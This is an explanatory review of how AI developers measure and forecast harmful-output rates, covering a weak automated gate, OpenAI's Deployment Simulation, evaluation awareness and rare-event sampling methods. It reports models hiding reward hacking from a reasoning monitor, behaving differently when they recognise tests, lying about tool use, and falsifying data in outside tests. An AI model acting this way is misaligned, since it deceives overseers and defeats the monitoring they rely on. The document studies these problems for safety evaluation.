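All these methods assume that the classifier's output carries some information about the harm. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an automated check whose output carried almost none. The system being tested was an AI agent that took food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand in English and Mandarin. A program simulated conversations from 34 kinds of scenario, mostly with five to nine user messages each. A language model judged every conversation, and a separate pass-or-fail "gate" decided whether a problem counted as a failure.

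People then read the full transcripts, including the agent's actions in the ordering software. They recorded a pattern of failure only if it recurred across several conversations, scenarios or languages. In one batch they found nine patterns, and the gate had caught two of them. With so few patterns, the interval for that catch rate runs from 6% to 55%. In a batch of 100 conversations, the gate had marked none as failures, but people confirmed 23 distinct defects. Pooled across batches, the gate caught about 18% of the patterns, a figure the researchers treat only as an order of magnitude.

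The automated checks mostly missed problems that spanned several messages. In one scenario, a user asked what was in the cart, mentioned a dairy allergy and told the agent to confirm the order anyway. To spot a dangerous reply, the judge has to compare the allergy with the items already in the cart. The judge had only three categories (intent, brand voice and personalisation), and it classified this kind of problem under brand voice.

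The title makes the language model judge sound worse than it was. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of those notes described faults in the cart or the order confirmation. But nobody had connected the judge's scores to the gate, which failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't reply or broke a fixed rule, so all 220 passed. The low recall therefore came mostly from a design mistake. Still, an outsider would see the same 0% failure rate from a company with this gate as from one with a flawless agent.

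Here the measured rate is zero, so the Rogan–Gladen correction gives zero or less whatever the recall is, even though people had found 23 defects. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a gate that flags nothing puts no limit on the true rate unless there is independent human evidence.

That evidence can be an estimate of recall. If a classifier flags none of 10,000 responses and its recall is at least 20%, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03% ÷ 0.2, or 0.15%. With a recall of 80%, the bound is about 0.04%. But the gate caught none of the 23 defects in the second batch, so its recall there might have been zero. With zero recall, any number of unflagged responses would give no upper bound on the harmful rate.

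For a gate that does flag something, Zhang and colleagues calculate that a reported defect rate of 10% could mean a true rate of 29% to 56%. That range is only illustrative, because they never measured the gate's false positive rate and they used its recall for recurring patterns, not for individual messages. The simulated conversations also included more difficult, many-step orders than real customers would place, so the gate would probably do better in normal use. Human reviewers miss defects too. When two people separately labelled 80 conversations, they disagreed on eight, and in seven of those one of them had missed a genuine defect.

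### When worse detection looks like progress

If people check every flag and discard the false ones, the published rate is the true rate multiplied by the classifier's recall. So the published rate can fall because the system got safer or because the classifier got worse. A drop in recall from 80% to 40% halves the published rate, just as halving the true rate would.

Recall can change unintentionally when a deployer switches to a newer language model for labelling or the supplier updates the old one. Dobi and colleagues found that recall differed by more than ten percentage points between models, so Pinterest fixes the model version where it can and tests every update against expert labels. Improving the classifier can also change a rate based on raw flags. Halving the false positive rate in the first example would cut the measured rate from 0.108% to 0.058%, even though users would still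 get the same answers.

A deployer can also lower recall by using the same classifier to block responses and to measure the harmful rate. If it blocks every response the classifier flags, then runs the same classifier on the responses users received, the classifier will flag none of them. In the first example, the deployer would measure a rate of zero, while users would still get the 20 harmful responses per million that the classifier misses. Pinterest avoids this by keeping its measuring model separate from the models it uses to enforce its rules.

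Training a model against a detector can have a similar effect. Models sometimes "reward hack", meaning they get a high score in training through a shortcut instead of doing the task. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read it for signs of hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally covered this written reasoning, and open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%.

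The model was still taking shortcuts. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the model's safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon*. Features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common during training. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

The highest possible recall for a monitor that reads only the reasoning therefore fell from about 89% to 64%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, as the features in the solutions did, such a monitor would have found about 10% fewer of them. Someone who only counted words about hacking would have seen a 61% drop and might have reported it as a success.

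This small run did not produce a released model, and it concerned shortcuts in training, not harmful answers to users. But there is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the model's reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. A deployer runs the same risk if it trains a chatbot to avoid a classifier's flags and then uses that classifier to measure harm.

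Retesting the classifier on old examples would catch a bad software update, but it might not catch this problem, because the new failures don't look like the old ones. People would have to read random samples of unflagged outputs from before and after the change. If the true rate stayed at 0.01% and recall fell from 80% to 40%, a sample of 250,000 unflagged outputs would contain about five harmful ones before the change and about 15 after it.

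## Can a company predict the rate before release?

A company that measures its harmful-output rate on production traffic gets the result only after release. It can run tests earlier, but tests built from hard cases don't show how often the model will fail in ordinary use. In June 2026, OpenAI published Deployment Simulation, a method for estimating that rate before release by giving a new model conversations that people have already had with an older one. The method predicted the direction of large changes well, but overall it was no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change.

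### How Deployment Simulation works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to and including that message.
2. Discard the current model's answer and generate a new one with the unreleased model.
3. Search the new answers automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
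4. Fix a grading prompt for each known kind of misbehaviour and have a language model grade the new answers. The share it marks as bad is the forecast.
5. After release, grade the new model's real answers in the same way and compare the two rates.

The old conversations supply a realistic mix of requests, so the company doesn't have to guess what people will ask. The method simulates only one answer per conversation, so it can't capture how users would have reacted to the new model. In early experiments, though, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

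The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe answers about self-harm. The other nine were mostly misaligned behaviour, such as inventing a tool's results.

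The forecasts and the rates observed after release both excluded conversations with OpenAI's employees and with people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They also excluded Temporary Chats, conversations with file attachments, and use of ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and software that outside developers had built on the models. Even a perfect match between the two would therefore give no information about business customers.

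A match also wouldn't show that the grader was right, because its mistakes affect both rates.

### What the researchers expected

Williams and colleagues put three hypotheses on record before seeing the results. They expected the simulation to be more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as GPT-5.2's, and more accurate than estimates based on OpenAI's hard test prompts (its Production Benchmarks). They also expected to find no new kind of misaligned behaviour in 0.003% or more of GPT-5.4's answers.

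The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use these later forecasts, which were blind but not made before the release.

### What the simulation got right and wrong

The simulation did best at predicting the direction of large changes. In 13 cases, the real rate of a category of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), compared with seven (54%) for the hard prompts. Across all categories, including those without hard prompts, it correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the large changes.

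Thirteen cases is a small sample, and the two methods differed on only five of them. The simulation was right on all five, but three concerned extremism, where every model had passed every hard prompt, so the hard prompts could not predict a change in either direction. A forecaster also doesn't know in advance which rates will change a lot. When small changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16.

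The forecasts of GPT-5.4's actual rates ranged from excellent to badly wrong:

| Misbehaviour (per 100,000 answers) | Observed for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
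| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was about 21 times too low. It implied that OpenAI had nearly eliminated the problem, but the rate then tripled.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its pre-release forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 15 or 6.7. Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between predicted and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

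Even a crude forecast could achieve a similar correlation, because fabricated facts are always far more common than extremism, which makes it easy to put the categories in roughly the right order. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes nothing had changed since GPT-5.2.

The preregistered comparison with that assumption also showed no advantage. The researchers scored each forecast p by how surprising the observed count would be if p were the true rate. For K bad answers out of N, the score is:

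score = −[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

The simulation had the better (lower) score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Three categories largely determined this result. The simulation's gain from a good forecast for lying about tools almost exactly offset its loss from a bad forecast for fabricated facts, and its worse score on calculator hacking then put it behind on average.

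Many rates had barely changed since GPT-5.2, so predicting no change was often nearly right. The simulation came closer to the observed rate than that prediction did in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It came closer in only three of the nine categories that changed less, because the simulation makes errors even when the model's behaviour stays the same. It is therefore more useful for warning of large changes than for estimating exact rates.

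The evidence that the simulation predicts exact rates better than the hard prompts is weaker than one might expect from the 92%. With the forecasts from before the release, the simulation scored better in seven of nine categories, with a p-value of 0.13. If the two methods were equally accurate, a result this good would occur about 13% of the time. With the April forecasts, it scored better in eight of nine, with a p-value of 0.006. The researchers then found a mistake that had made the hard-prompt estimates look worse than they were. After they corrected it, the simulation was ahead in six of nine, with a p-value of 0.047. Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmation, because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

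The third hypothesis held up, since the researchers found no new kind of misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.4's traffic. With about 700,000 answers, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.0004%. Their threshold of 0.003% was higher because they assumed only that their search would notice a behaviour that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new behaviours. As evidence that the search works, they ran it on a simulation of the GPT-5.1 release, and it found calculator hacking, which first appeared in that model. But this tested the search on only one fairly common behaviour, which they already knew about.

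### Where the errors came from

To find out why forecasts went wrong, the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. The model and the users' requests were the same as in real use, so any gap between the simulated and real rates, apart from chance, had to come from the simulation itself. The researchers then compared this simulation with the original forecast, which used GPT-5.2's conversations, to measure the effect of changes in what people asked.

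The simulation caused most of the largest errors. If it had reproduced real conditions perfectly, the biggest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated the answers with different software from the system that serves ChatGPT's users. They have since fixed this.

Simulation is harder when a model uses tools, because a coding agent may take hundreds of actions that depend on the state of files and websites at the time. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the simulation is supposed to predict, so the researchers had a second language model invent the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, asking another model to pick the real session from each pair of real and simulated sessions. At first, this judge mistook the simulated session for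 the real one only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator could also use the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network access.

Rates also drifted while the same model was in use. For the typical category, the rate varied more within one model's release than between one model and the next, but for the categories with the largest variation, it changed more between models.

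OpenAI also updated the standing instructions it gives its models, so the model may not have been the only thing that changed within a release. Chance probably explains some of the drift too. If the weekly rates come from the study's roughly 200,000 GPT-5 conversations, spread over 14 weeks, each week has only about 14,000 conversations. A misbehaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would then appear once or twice a week, and an increase from one case to two would double the measured rate.

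A published rate that covers only two weeks, such as the researchers' March figure for GPT-5.4, may not hold for the next few months. A deployer could also make a new model look safer by comparing its rate in a good week with the old model's rate in a bad week. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling conversations from the most recent traffic, though a longer period would be less sensitive to seasonal changes.

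### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can distort any rate based on tests, because the model may behave differently with real users. Suppose a model recognises 90% of test prompts and always behaves well on them, but misbehaves on 1% of the requests it takes to be real. Its failure rate on the test will be 0.1%. If it mistakes 5% of real requests for tests, its failure rate in use will be 0.95%, more than nine times as high. The test rate can also be too high, if a model is careless in tests because it treats nothing in them as real.

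Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in three ways, using conversations in which GPT-5.2 wrote the responses. First, they asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 whether each conversation was a test. Second, they searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment. Third, they looked for any reasoning about how the model might be graded or monitored, which they call metagaming.

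| Type of conversation | Labelled as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests of scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests of reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Tests of capability | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.8–29.1% |

The detector mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests involved schoolwork or people trying out the model's abilities.

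The first column shows that a model can identify tests when asked, not that it does so unprompted. The other two are more relevant to a failure rate, but they depend on the model writing down what it has noticed. By all three measures, the simulated conversations looked much more like real use than the traditional tests did.

That may not last as models improve. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI simulated its staff's coding tasks with its newer model, Astra. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original sessions. Those sessions came from several models, so differences between models may explain part of the gap. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than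 GPT-5.6 Sol.

Awareness of being evaluated was far more common in tests by Apollo Research, an outside group that studies deception by AI. Across these tests, Astra mentioned that it was being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it did. In one scenario, it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. Partly because of Astra's awareness, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

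### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Outside researchers can't run the same simulation because companies keep their users' conversations private. Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. People got free access to older ChatGPT models in exchange for agreeing to share their chats. The researchers took 100,000 of these conversations and generated new final answers with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

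Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when the researchers used recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were also right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would have the lower rate of a given misbehaviour, compared with 50% for guessing. That is accurate enough for a rough check. If a company published a rate of 1 per 100,000 and a WildChat simulation gave 50 per 100,000, outsiders would have good reason to ask how the company got its figure.

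In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report on a version with more models in which 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. Such a forecast can't settle disagreements smaller than that. Errors were far larger for misbehaviour that often involves tools or long tasks, which are rare in WildChat. About two-thirds of its sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

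Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning. This reasoning helps a grader distinguish a lie from a mistake, and hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. The effect was largest for answers that concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. Eleven of those models also appeared in results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented scenarios, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order. But this doesn't show that WildChat can predict production rates at the other companies, because the researchers didn't have those rates. The judge was also an OpenAI model, which might have biased the results in favour of OpenAI's models.

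### Has OpenAI checked its later forecasts?

OpenAI has since included forecasts in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, but it has done less to check them. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) estimated that about 0.056% of the model's answers would break OpenAI's harassment policy, not counting the effect of other safeguards. It called the method experimental and warned of "significant biases" in some estimates.

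Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) put the harassment rate for GPT-5.6 Sol at 8.6 per 100,000, or 0.0086%, less than a sixth of the earlier figure. OpenAI had changed its method since April, which probably explains most of the drop. When it simulated both models with the same method, it found no significant difference in harassment.

OpenAI said these changes also made it infeasible to check the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly against the rates observed after release, and promised to prioritise such checks in future cards. It did compare GPT-5.5's real traffic with a new simulation of the same traffic. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. This comparison tests how realistic the simulation is, but not whether it can predict what happens when users move to a new model.

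The same card contains one rough check of a forecast. A simulation of coding work inside OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI then monitored its staff's real use and reported increases "of similar magnitude", but it did not publish the observed rates.

The forecasts in September's Astra card covered only coding work by OpenAI's staff. The simulation produced 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 tasks (0.063%), compared with 73 (0.135%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. The card's sections on model safety and alignment don't compare July's ChatGPT forecasts with the rates observed since. Publishing those rates next to the forecasts would show whether the method has improved since GPT-5.4.

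### Failures too rare to simulate

OpenAI says that its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Google's rate of one in 7 million is 35 times lower.

If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million conversations has less than a 10% chance of containing even one case. Reaching a 95% chance would take about 30 million simulated conversations.

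Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting the estimate for the oversampling, much as Pinterest does. This would help find rare failures on requests people already make, but it would not find failures on requests people start making only when a more capable model or a new tool becomes available. They therefore still recommend separate tests for rare, severe harm.

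## What happens to a low rate when requests are repeated millions of times?

A failure too rare to show up in a simulation can still happen every day. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a harmful-output rate of one in 10 million means about 250 harmful answers a day. Repeating requests doesn't change the rate, but it increases the number of harmful answers. Someone who keeps asking the same thing also has more chances of getting one.

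Asking again can work because a model picks each token partly at random, so its answers vary. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which doesn't exist. The model wrote in one answer that it couldn't find reliable information, but in another it described a small to medium-sized octopus from the coastal waters of the Indo-Pacific.

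Each request has its own probability of getting a harmful answer, and the overall rate is the average of these probabilities across all requests sent. Suppose testers send 10,000 different requests once each and get one harmful answer. This could mean that every request has a one in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, or that one request always gets one and the rest never do.

Testers can check whether a harmful answer came from a request that always fails or from a small risk shared by all requests by sending the same request another 100 times. If every request carries a risk of about 1 in 10,000, they have a 99% chance of seeing no more harmful answers. If that one request always fails, they will see 100. The deployer could then block that request, but would have nothing specific to block if the risk were spread over every request.

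### Ten thousand answers to the same request

Angell and colleagues measured this variation with 313 harmful requests from a benchmark called StrongREJECT, such as how to write a deceptive email that gets people to reveal their banking details. None of the requests used a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get around a model's safety training. The researchers first collected one answer to each request from each of five open models, with the model always choosing the most likely next token. They then collected 10,000 answers to each request with the usual randomness switched on. Another language model scored every answer from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.75 counted as harmful.

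| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the number of requests with a harmful answer rose from five to about 232, or 74.0%. That percentage is the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000, not the share of answers that were harmful. If each of those 232 requests had produced exactly one harmful answer, only 0.0074% of the model's 3.13 million answers would have been harmful.

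Counting this way also increases the effect of the judge's false flags, as long conversations do. But if the judge made mistakes equally often on all five models, the Olmo result limits false flags to about 18% of requests for each model, which is too few to explain Llama's 74.0%.

The number of attempts also affected which model looked safer. With few answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 answers per request the order reversed. A company that compared the two models on a few answers per request could have picked the one more likely to give a harmful answer to a user who keeps trying.

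These are small open models, and every request was chosen because it was harmful, so we can't assume the percentages apply to a commercial chatbot. But the results do show that a model's refusal on the first attempt is weak evidence that it will refuse on the thousandth.

### Importance sampling

Collecting 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, and still too few for the rarest failures. Importance sampling can reduce the number needed. Researchers draw answers from a second distribution in which harmful ones are common, then reweight them to find out how often the real model would have given them. The weight is the likelihood ratio: the probability of the answer under the real model, p(x), divided by its probability under the second distribution, q(x). For k answers to one request:

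estimated probability = (1/k) × sum of [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Pinterest's weighted sampling uses the same kind of correction, but it picks from existing content, while importance sampling generates new answers.

Suppose a request has only one possible harmful answer, which the model gives once in 10,000 attempts and the second distribution gives once in five. The likelihood ratio is 0.0001 ÷ 0.2, or 0.0005. About 100 of 500 draws from the second distribution will be harmful, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 ÷ 500 = 0.0001, which matches the model's actual rate. If 110 draws happen to be harmful, the estimate is only 10% too high. If we instead drew 500 ordinary answers from the model, there would be a 95% chance that none were harmful.

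Real requests have many possible harmful answers, and the second distribution may rarely produce some of them. Suppose there are two, A and B, each with a probability of 0.00005 under the model, so the true rate is 0.0001. The second distribution produces A once in five draws but B only once in 100,000. Estimates from runs of 500 draws are then correct on average, but almost none are close to the true rate. In 99.5% of runs, B never appears and the estimate is about half the true rate. When B appears, its likelihood ratio of 5 raises the estimate to 0.01, which is 100 times too high.

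Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage. They monitor the effective sample size, which drops when a few heavily weighted answers dominate the estimate. But that check only covers answers that have appeared. In the example, B is usually missing and every harmful draw has the same weight, so the effective sample size doesn't drop.

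Angell and colleagues found that importance sampling generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the results from 10,000 ordinary answers. They could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The reduction is far smaller than in the example with one harmful answer, presumably because the weights of real harmful answers vary so much.

The comparison is least convincing for the rarest failures. If a request has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, 10,000 attempts will produce only one on average, so the figure used to check the estimate is itself unreliable. The comparison also excludes requests for which ordinary sampling found no harmful answers.

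The researchers also tested importance sampling on 40 harmless questions, 20 that might lead a model to flatter the user and 20 that might lead it to invent facts. It was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and it helped most with flattery, the rarer problem. Outsiders can't use this version on closed models because it requires access to the weights.

### Small changes in wording

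People also repeat a request in different words. Angell and colleagues used another model, Grok-3, to reword 309 of the harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the model being tested. Grok-3 refused to reword the other four, which concerned biosecurity.

Rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 alternatives. If users chose among the 26 versions at random and the other 25 never produced a harmful answer, the average probability would be about 0.7%, nearly 8,000 times the original wording's rate.

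Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates the effect, because the highest one may be partly luck. The researchers therefore checked 100 of the requests by ordinary sampling, with 100 answers each:

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, original wording | Requests with a harmful answer, worst rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

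The effect is clearly real, but not all of it comes from wording, because some of Grok's versions also softened the request. One changed a user who wanted to "trick" a shop into a refund into a user who was only thinking of disputing the charge, which a model might reasonably help with.

A test that words each request only one way can therefore give a rate that depends heavily on the wording chosen. Testing more wordings reduces this dependence and shows how the probabilities are spread. Let F be the share of test requests whose probability of a harmful answer is at or below some threshold. If new requests come from the same population, the formula for repeated exposure gives the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds the threshold as 1 − F^n.

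Angell and colleagues tested this formula by splitting the 7,725 rewordings at random and using 30% of them to predict the rest. The predictions were close, but the random split probably put versions of the same request on both sides, which would make the task easier than predicting new requests.

The formula can't predict anything worse than the test set contains. If no test request is above the threshold, F is 1 and the predicted chance that any new request will exceed it is zero, even among a billion.

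### Forecasting the worst request

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Anthropic researchers, describes a method meant to forecast from a few hundred test requests how dangerous the worst request would be among tens of thousands.

The method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that it is the Gumbel distribution. They first turn each request's probability of a harmful answer, p, into a score that rises with p:

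score = −log(−log p)

If the assumption holds, the share of requests above a given score, S, follows a simple pattern among the highest scores. Its logarithm falls in a straight line:

log S = a × score + b

The slope a is negative. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set. To forecast the score that only one request in n exceeds, they set S to 1/n and solve:

forecast score = −(log n + b) / a

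In terms of probabilities, the line means that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose that about one test request in 100 has a probability of at least one in 10,000, and about one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 1,000. Using natural logarithms, −log p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a drop of a quarter. If it keeps falling by a quarter, the forecasts are:

| Number of requests | Forecast probability of a harmful answer to the worst request |
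|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% |

Researchers can make such a forecast without seeing a harmful answer during the test, as long as they can calculate the probabilities another way. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability that the model would write one fixed sentence containing dangerous information. This is quick because the model computes those probabilities anyway, but it leaves out every other way of giving the same information.

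The main experiments tested two Claude models and their base models on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast how likely the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000 was to produce a harmful output. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000.

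The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been off by far more than a factor of ten. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. An underestimate could lead a company to release an unsafe model.

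Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when each request is answered once. The calculation is like the formula for repeated exposure, except that each request has its own probability. They used 1,000 test requests to make forecasts for up to 500,000, and these were off by a factor of about 20 on average. The chance of at least one harmful answer could be high even when no single request was likely to produce one.

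A smaller experiment used 100 to 500 sampled answers per request from Claude 3.5 Haiku, each checked for a key piece of information. The forecasts were off by an average factor of only about 1.5. But they extended to just 10,000 requests, and a few hundred answers can't reveal very small probabilities, so there was less room for very large errors.

The method also worked fairly well outside deliberate misuse. The researchers wrote about 100,000 sets of standing instructions for an AI assistant and asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. On individual questions, the method's forecasts of the highest probability of choosing the bad option were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's multiple-choice answers might not match its behavior in open-ended use.

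### When the straight line fails

According to *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), the forecast works only if the line stays nearly straight up to the size of the deployment and the test set contains the kinds of request that will cause the worst failures.

A small test set can easily break the second condition. Suppose an especially risky kind of request makes up 0.32% of traffic. A test set of 44 requests has an 87% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 891 requests has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test set contains none, its ten highest scores come only from ordinary requests, and the forecast can be far too low even if the line fits those scores well.

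Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real WildChat prompts labeled toxic in the dataset. For eleven open models, they measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the forecast was too low for every model at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was furthest below the actual probability, the actual probability was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to predict.

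This was a demanding test, with fewer than half as many prompts as Jones and colleagues' smallest test set. An offensive first word is also a poor measure of whether a whole reply is harmful. With 5,000 test prompts and a similar score, forecasts for one small model were slightly too high on average. When researchers place test scores on the line in the standard way, random noise tends to push the forecast upwards. This may help explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated.

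The forecast can also fail when behaviour changes after release, as attackers adapt to the model and users find new purposes for it. Jones and colleagues tested only changes in the number of requests, not in the kind. Their largest deployments were at most about 1,000 times larger than the test sets, whereas going from 1,000 test requests to 2.5 billion messages a day would mean extrapolating by a factor of 2.5 million. They expected the method to work at larger scales but did not test this because checking the forecasts would have been too expensive.

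### What changed in 2026

Angell and colleagues remove one of the main weaknesses in the 2025 method, its reliance on one fixed sentence. They use importance sampling to estimate the probability that a model gives any answer a judge considers harmful. They suggest using these estimates in the forecasts of Jones and colleagues, but they did not test that combination.

Yang and colleagues point out that the importance sampling in that study needs examples of the harmful behaviour, which are hard to get when the behaviour is very rare. Their own version doesn't need them. They tested it on more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. For the rarest events in their most easily checked tests, such as whether certain tokens appear in a text, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. This is good evidence that the method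 can estimate very low rates, but the two models tested were small, and checking for a token is much easier than checking for harm.

Liu and colleagues pause the model partway through its answers and copy the partial answers that seem most likely to turn harmful, so they don't need a second distribution. If they make ten copies of a partial answer with a weight of 0.01, each copy gets a weight of 0.001, so the total stays the same. They prove that the estimate is right on average even if they misjudge which answers are risky. A deployer that changes its definition of harm can also reuse the same answers, whereas a second distribution built around the old definition may underrepresent answers that the new definition covers.

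Schwarzer and Niekum instead trained the model to make its worst failures easier to forecast. Their first attempts on the toxic prompts improved the forecasts, but the models' replies collapsed, mostly into asterisks. A gentler version of the training cut the squared forecast error to about a third, and the models still answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. A deployer who used this kind of training would need a separate measure of harm, as with a chatbot trained to avoid a classifier's flags.

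Most of these sampling methods measure one request at a time. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) vary the requests instead, and need no access to the model's internals. They break a rare event into steps that are each common enough to measure. For example, if 10% of prompts produce a long answer, 10% of those produce a very long one, and 10% of those produce an extremely long one, the probability of an extremely long answer is 0.1%. As few as 200 queries were enough for an estimate.

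They applied the method to runaway answers from 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But they generated their prompts with a mathematical procedure rather than taking them from users, and they warn against reading the results as rates in deployment.

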